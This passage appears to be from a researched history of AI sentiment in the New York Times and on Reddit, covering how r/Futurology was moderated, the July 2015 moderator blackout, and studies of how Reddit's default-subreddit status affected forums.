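The best evidence on the press is Fast and Horvitz's *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots from the more than 3 million articles the New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016. Three paid workers rated each paragraph from pessimistic to optimistic and marked whether it expressed particular hopes or fears.

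Coverage of AI rose sharply from late 2009, and throughout the thirty years optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one. As a share of articles about AI, those expressing fear of losing control of it were more than three times as common in recent years as in the 1980s. Worry about jobs also increased sharply. But loss of control came up only 231 times in the whole collection, and Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if just one of three workers had marked it. When they checked this rule on fear of military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express that fear. The trend is believable, but the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

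Fast and Horvitz then looked for the same trend on Reddit. They trained a program on the marked Times paragraphs to recognise fear of losing control, and ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that contained the words "artificial intelligence". The share of posts expressing this fear followed a similar trend to the one in the Times. In a sample of 100 posts, the program was right about 80% of the time when it detected the fear. Because it was trained on newspaper prose, it may have missed people who expressed the fear through jokes about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. The analysis also treated Reddit as a whole. The similar trends do not show whether users were following the press or both were reacting to the same events.

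*Emotional talk about robotic technologies on Reddit* (Savela, Garcia and colleagues, 2021) has the largest sample for general tone, with 2.8 million comments that mentioned AI, posted between January 2006 and October 2018. A program that scores the emotional content of words classed 57% of the comments as positive and 34% as negative. Comments about bots and automation were more positive still. But on a sample of 500 comments about robots and AI, the program agreed with human readers about which ones were positive only 61% of the time, not far above what guessing would achieve. It could misclassify a warning such as Hawking's sentence about an AI that is "extremely good at accomplishing its goals", because the sentence is full of positive words.

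Savela, Pellert and colleagues (2025) studied 455,634 posts from 2005 to 2018, rather than comments, in *Affective, cognitive, and contextual cues in Reddit posts on artificial intelligence*. Using similar automated tools, they found that the language was generally more analytical than emotional, and that users engaged more with analytical posts than with emotional ones. How positive the posts were depended on the context. The prevalence of analytical language fits the questions that reached Hawking, nearly all of which contained an argument, but the finding is an average over thirteen years and thousands of forums.

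*Tweeting AI* (Manikonda, Dudley and Kambhampati, 2017) found that Reddit posts about AI were more positive than tweets, but its sample did not include r/Futurology, which limits the comparison's use here. The 21,420 Reddit posts came from r/artificial, r/machinelearning and r/datascience, and most were written between November 2016 and March 2017. These forums are for people who work with the technology or want to. The biggest single topic was careers in data science, at 23% of posts, and people asking how to get a job in a field are likely to be fairly positive about it.

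These studies suggest that most AI discussion on Reddit and most coverage in the New York Times was not fearful, though a growing minority of both expressed fear of losing control of AI. The difference readers noticed was probably between long discussions and headlines, since the headlines about Hawking and Musk were much more alarming than the average article about AI.

r/Futurology had become gloomier by the time anyone measured it separately. Qi, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era*, collected 1,498 of its comments from the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and found more negative than positive ones and a greater interest in social consequences than on the technical forums. Across 39 subreddits devoted to AI, 31% of posts up to June 2025 expressed trust in generative AI and 26% distrust, according to Drexel University's *What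 Do People Really Think About Generative AI?* In early 2026 the most negative threads about AI safety seem to have concerned lost jobs, machine-written spam and distrust of particular companies, more than human extinction.

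## Growth, moderation and the end of default status

In April 2014, when r/Futurology had 163,000 subscribers, its 28 moderators were still trying to run it by agreement. In the recruiting thread that Alfonso quoted, Xenophon1 called them "a tight-knit meta-mind". They had voted on every deletion and ban until the forum reached about 100,000 subscribers, then "reluctantly" adopted what Xenophon1 called more austere methods. Software deleted some comments automatically, and the moderators banned certain websites. They still voted on major decisions and unclear cases, and held longer discussions in a separate subreddit, r/FuturologyModerators.

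Voting on every removal works only while removals are rare, because each vote takes several people's time. A filter takes almost no one's time, but banning a website blocks its good articles along with its bad ones, and the publisher loses any readers the forum would have sent. Still, r/Futurology used automation more narrowly than r/technology had. By Xenophon1's account, software could remove a post only because of the site it linked to, not because of a word in its headline.

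### Rules for a much larger forum

In about August 2015, a moderator called mind_bomber wrote in an introduction on LessWrong that r/Futurology had grown from "several thousand" to over 3.5 million subscribers in their time there. The first number is imprecise, since the forum already had about 18,000 subscribers in August 2012. The second is plausible, and implies that the forum gained roughly 7,000 subscribers a day after it became a default. Keeping the old ratio of one moderator to 5,800 subscribers would have taken about 600 moderators.

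Default status also changed what moderators dealt with. In *The Civic Labor of Online Moderators*, Matias (2016) observed that many people read Reddit mainly through the combined feed and may not realise that each subreddit has its own rules, so removals often surprise them. Their complaints to moderators often included threats and racist slurs as well as arguments about policy. Some moderators answered accusations of censorship by calling themselves janitors. One team published a five-page report on its own removals.

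No dated copy of r/Futurology's rules from the default years is available, so there is no way to tell when each rule was introduced. A copy of the sidebar from about 2025 lists 13 rules. Accounts had to be more than a day old to comment and more than five days old to post. Users who posted a link had to add a comment suggesting how it related to the future. The moderators banned memes, restricted reposts, and told users to avoid sites that mostly republished other people's work. The sidebar also linked to a blacklist of websites, a guide to the quality of sources and a page about how the moderators worked.

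One of these rules required titles to represent a submission "accurately and truthfully". Moderators may have written it much later, but if it was in force in November 2014, it would have given them a reason to remove a post claiming that Musk had predicted killer robots within five years. Gaps like this became harder to fill in August 2025, when, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his weblog, Reddit stopped the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages, from copying its threads and comments. Anyone studying the period now depends largely on earlier copies.

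The moderators of r/Futurology came to recruit through a formal application. The form, which is undated, was for "full" moderators, who would decide policy, enforce rules and deal with the community. The word "full" suggests that other moderators had narrower powers. Applicants needed an account at least six months old and more than 500 points from votes on their comments, and the team preferred people who had moderated before.

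Some of the work was closer to editing. mind_bomber had helped with AMAs by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and the writers David Brin and Kevin Kelly, and kept a glossary on the forum for general readers. *Glossary of Futurology* (mind_bomber, 2015), a copy posted to LessWrong that August, covered artificial general intelligence and "friendly" AI alongside graphene, esports and basic income, so newcomers could look up terms used in warnings about AI. It defined an existential risk as an event that could do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". This is much broader than Bostrom's definition, which covers only human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A severe recession would arguably meet the glossary's definition. Nobody raised this in the seven comments on LessWrong, which were all about formatting.

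### The blackout of July 2015

Moderators did all this without pay, and on 2 July 2015 many of them went on strike after Reddit dismissed an employee without telling them. They disabled more than 2,200 subreddits, which cut off millions of subscribers and much of Reddit's advertising revenue. Matias reported that the company gave in within hours. Its chief executive, Ellen Pao, resigned a week later, and within two months Reddit had hired its first chief technical officer, partly to improve the software that moderators used.

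It is not clear whether r/Futurology joined the strike. The strike was large, but only about 4% of the roughly 52,700 subreddits active at the time took part, so its size doesn't show whether r/Futurology did. Joining would also not necessarily show what the forum's readers wanted. Some subreddits removed moderators who had joined without consulting anyone, while in others users held votes and sent waves of messages to pressure reluctant moderators to join.

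### Subscribers and active users

The best evidence on how default status affected a forum comes from Lin and colleagues, who analysed 45.7 million comments posted between January 2011 and September 2016. They chose ten subreddits that Reddit had made defaults, four on 17 July 2013 and six on 7 May 2014. r/Futurology also became a default on the second date but was not among the ten.

| Subreddit | Became a default | Subscribers in October 2016 (millions) | Growth in monthly active users in the following year |
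| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r/dataisbeautiful | May 2014 | 8.2 | 203.0% |
| r/Showerthoughts | May 2014 | 8.6 | 136.7% |
| r/nottheonion | May 2014 | 8.2 | 124.9% |
| r/OldSchoolCool | May 2014 | 8.0 | 79.4% |
| r/television | July 2013 | 9.4 | 76.9% |
| r/tifu | May 2014 | 8.4 | 60.8% |
| r/explainlikeimfive | July 2013 | 10.4 | 41.7% |
| r/nosleep | May 2014 | 7.8 | 7.9% |
| r/EarthPorn | July 2013 | 10.0 | 7.6% |
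| r/books | July 2013 | 9.7 | −8.5% |

The six subreddits promoted in May 2014 all had between 7.8 and 8.6 million subscribers in October 2016, even though their topics ranged from horror stories to charts. r/Futurology probably had close to 8 million too.

The number of active users grew at very different rates across the forums, so the subscriber totals mostly reflect how long each forum had been a default.

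r/nottheonion shows the gap within a single forum. Its subscribers increased more than twelvefold in the year after its promotion, while its monthly active users slightly more than doubled. The comparison exaggerates a little, because the growth rate for active users apparently leaves out the initial jump when the forum was promoted. But r/nosleep also gained well over a million subscribers that year, and its active users increased by only 7.9%.

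Lin and colleagues suggested a simple model of why active users level off. Each month a fixed share *p* of the active users leaves and *c* new ones arrive:

active users next month = (1 − *p*) × active users this month + *c*

The number of active users stops changing when departures equal arrivals, which happens at *c*/*p*. If a fifth of the active users leave every month, a forum with 2,000 newcomers a month settles at 10,000 active users. If default status raises the newcomers to 10,000 a month, it settles at 50,000. Subscriptions don't level off in this way, because people who lose interest usually stay subscribed. The model is only a sketch, and Lin and colleagues did not test it properly, but it explains how a forum can add thousands of subscribers a day without its discussions getting busier.

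According to heise's *More personalization*, Reddit eventually decided to replace subscriber counts with the number of accounts visiting each week, because subscriber counts reflected little more than a subreddit's age.

### Whether default status ruined forums

Many regulars believed that default status made discussion worse. O'Neill largely agreed, writing in May 2014 that discussion in most defaults deteriorated quickly and the core members then left. A post in r/books asking whether the forum had turned into a middle-school book club had just received 6,500 upvotes. The r/books moderators disagreed. One said that more users had meant more content, and another admitted that trolls had come too but said that bans and deletions dealt with them.

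Lin and colleagues could test this belief unusually well because Reddit's staff decided which forums to promote and when. When a forum grows by itself, it is hard to tell whether the growth changed the discussion or the discussion caused the growth. The researchers compared the year before promotion with the first six months after it and the year after that.

The average comment score fell by about 0.35 points in the first six months, then rose to about 0.30 points above its original level. A program searched for complaints, using phrases such as "troll post" and "stupid post". These phrases appeared in about 1.2% of comments beforehand, and this share fell by about a tenth of a percentage point in both later periods.

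Default status probably caused the dip, but the later improvement may have happened anyway. A score is a number of votes, not a percentage, so it can rise just because more people are voting. Lin and colleagues also found rising scores and slightly falling complaints, but no major dip, on r/facepalm, a forum of similar size that never became a default.

The averages could also hide unhappy regulars. Lin and colleagues did not separate old members from new ones, and they acknowledged that newcomers might have outnumbered dissatisfied members. A long-standing member who thought r/books had got worse could be right that it had lost what they used to enjoy, even if the typical reader in 2015 was content.

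In months of heavy moderation, when moderators deleted more than about 10.4% of comments, the average score was 0.61 points higher, a bigger difference than the dip. According to the paper's abstract, strong moderation also kept complaints down, but the estimated effect was small and not statistically significant. An earlier study of r/nosleep attributed that forum's survival to consistent enforcement by moderators, along with help from ordinary members and automatic tools.

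O'Neill's example of a good default was r/AskScience, whose moderators quickly deleted content and banned users under clearly explained rules. Strict moderation is easier there because moderators can check whether an answer has a source. It was harder on r/Futurology. Moderators could reject a meme or a misleading title, but nobody in 2015 could check a forecast about superintelligence against the facts.

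Lin and colleagues also tested whether promotion made forums more like the rest of Reddit. They trained a program to sort words into topics, using 69,000 comments from across the site, and measured how far each forum's mix of topics was from Reddit's as a whole. The distance did not change significantly after promotion. This is good evidence against the fear that defaults all become alike, but a forum could still have changed its subject, since r/Futurology, for example, could have moved from nanotechnology to basic income and stayed just as far from the average.

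Attention did change as forums grew, with active users concentrating on a smaller proportion of posts. Lin and colleagues measured this by linking any two users who had commented on at least two of the same posts in a month and counting each user's links. The exponent that describes the spread of links is lower when users are more concentrated. It had a power-law relationship with the number of active users, so a tenfold increase in users lowered it by about 30% whatever the forum's size. Adding a given number of people therefore had a larger effect in a smaller forum.

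If r/Futurology followed this pattern, its new readers mostly focused on a few very popular posts. A warning from Hawking or Musk that became one of those posts could have reached far more people than before May 2014, while a careful discussion lower down the page would have gained far fewer new readers.

### The end of the defaults

Reddit ended the default system in two steps, beginning in February 2017, when it stopped using the default subreddits to fill the front page for visitors without an account. It showed them r/popular instead, a feed of popular posts from across the site. Engadget's *Reddit mixes up its front page with new 'r/Popular' subreddit* explained that by choosing the defaults, Reddit had also chosen what these visitors saw, and that it wanted to avoid this kind of editorial control. Logged-in users still saw posts from the subreddits they subscribed to.

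Reddit already had a feed of everything, r/all, but Simbawulf, a staff member quoted by Digital Trends, said it contained a lot of adult material that logged-out visitors did not want to see. r/popular left out such material, along with subreddits that had opted out of r/all or that many users filtered from it. The Independent's *Reddit front page altered* reported that r/popular also excluded forums with a "narrow political focus", including The_Donald and SandersForPresident, and some devoted to particular video games. Some users protested that Reddit had designed the whole change to keep The_Donald off the front page.

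r/Futurology thus lost its reserved place among about fifty forums and had to compete with nearly all of Reddit. The loss was probably modest at first, since The Independent expected most posts on r/popular to come from the biggest subreddits anyway.

The second step came around May 2017, when Reddit stopped subscribing new accounts to the defaults, according to the reference site Mythos, which cites a Reddit announcement called *Testing a New Sign Up Experience*. r/Futurology no longer gained subscribers automatically when people joined the site, but it kept growing, and the sidebar copy from about 2025 shows 20.4 million subscribers.

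r/popular did not last as the introduction to Reddit either. In December 2025, a date given by Mythos, chief executive Steve Huffman announced in Reddit's *Beyond the Front Page of the Internet* that the company would retire the feed for new users, because it reflected the tastes of Reddit's most active members.
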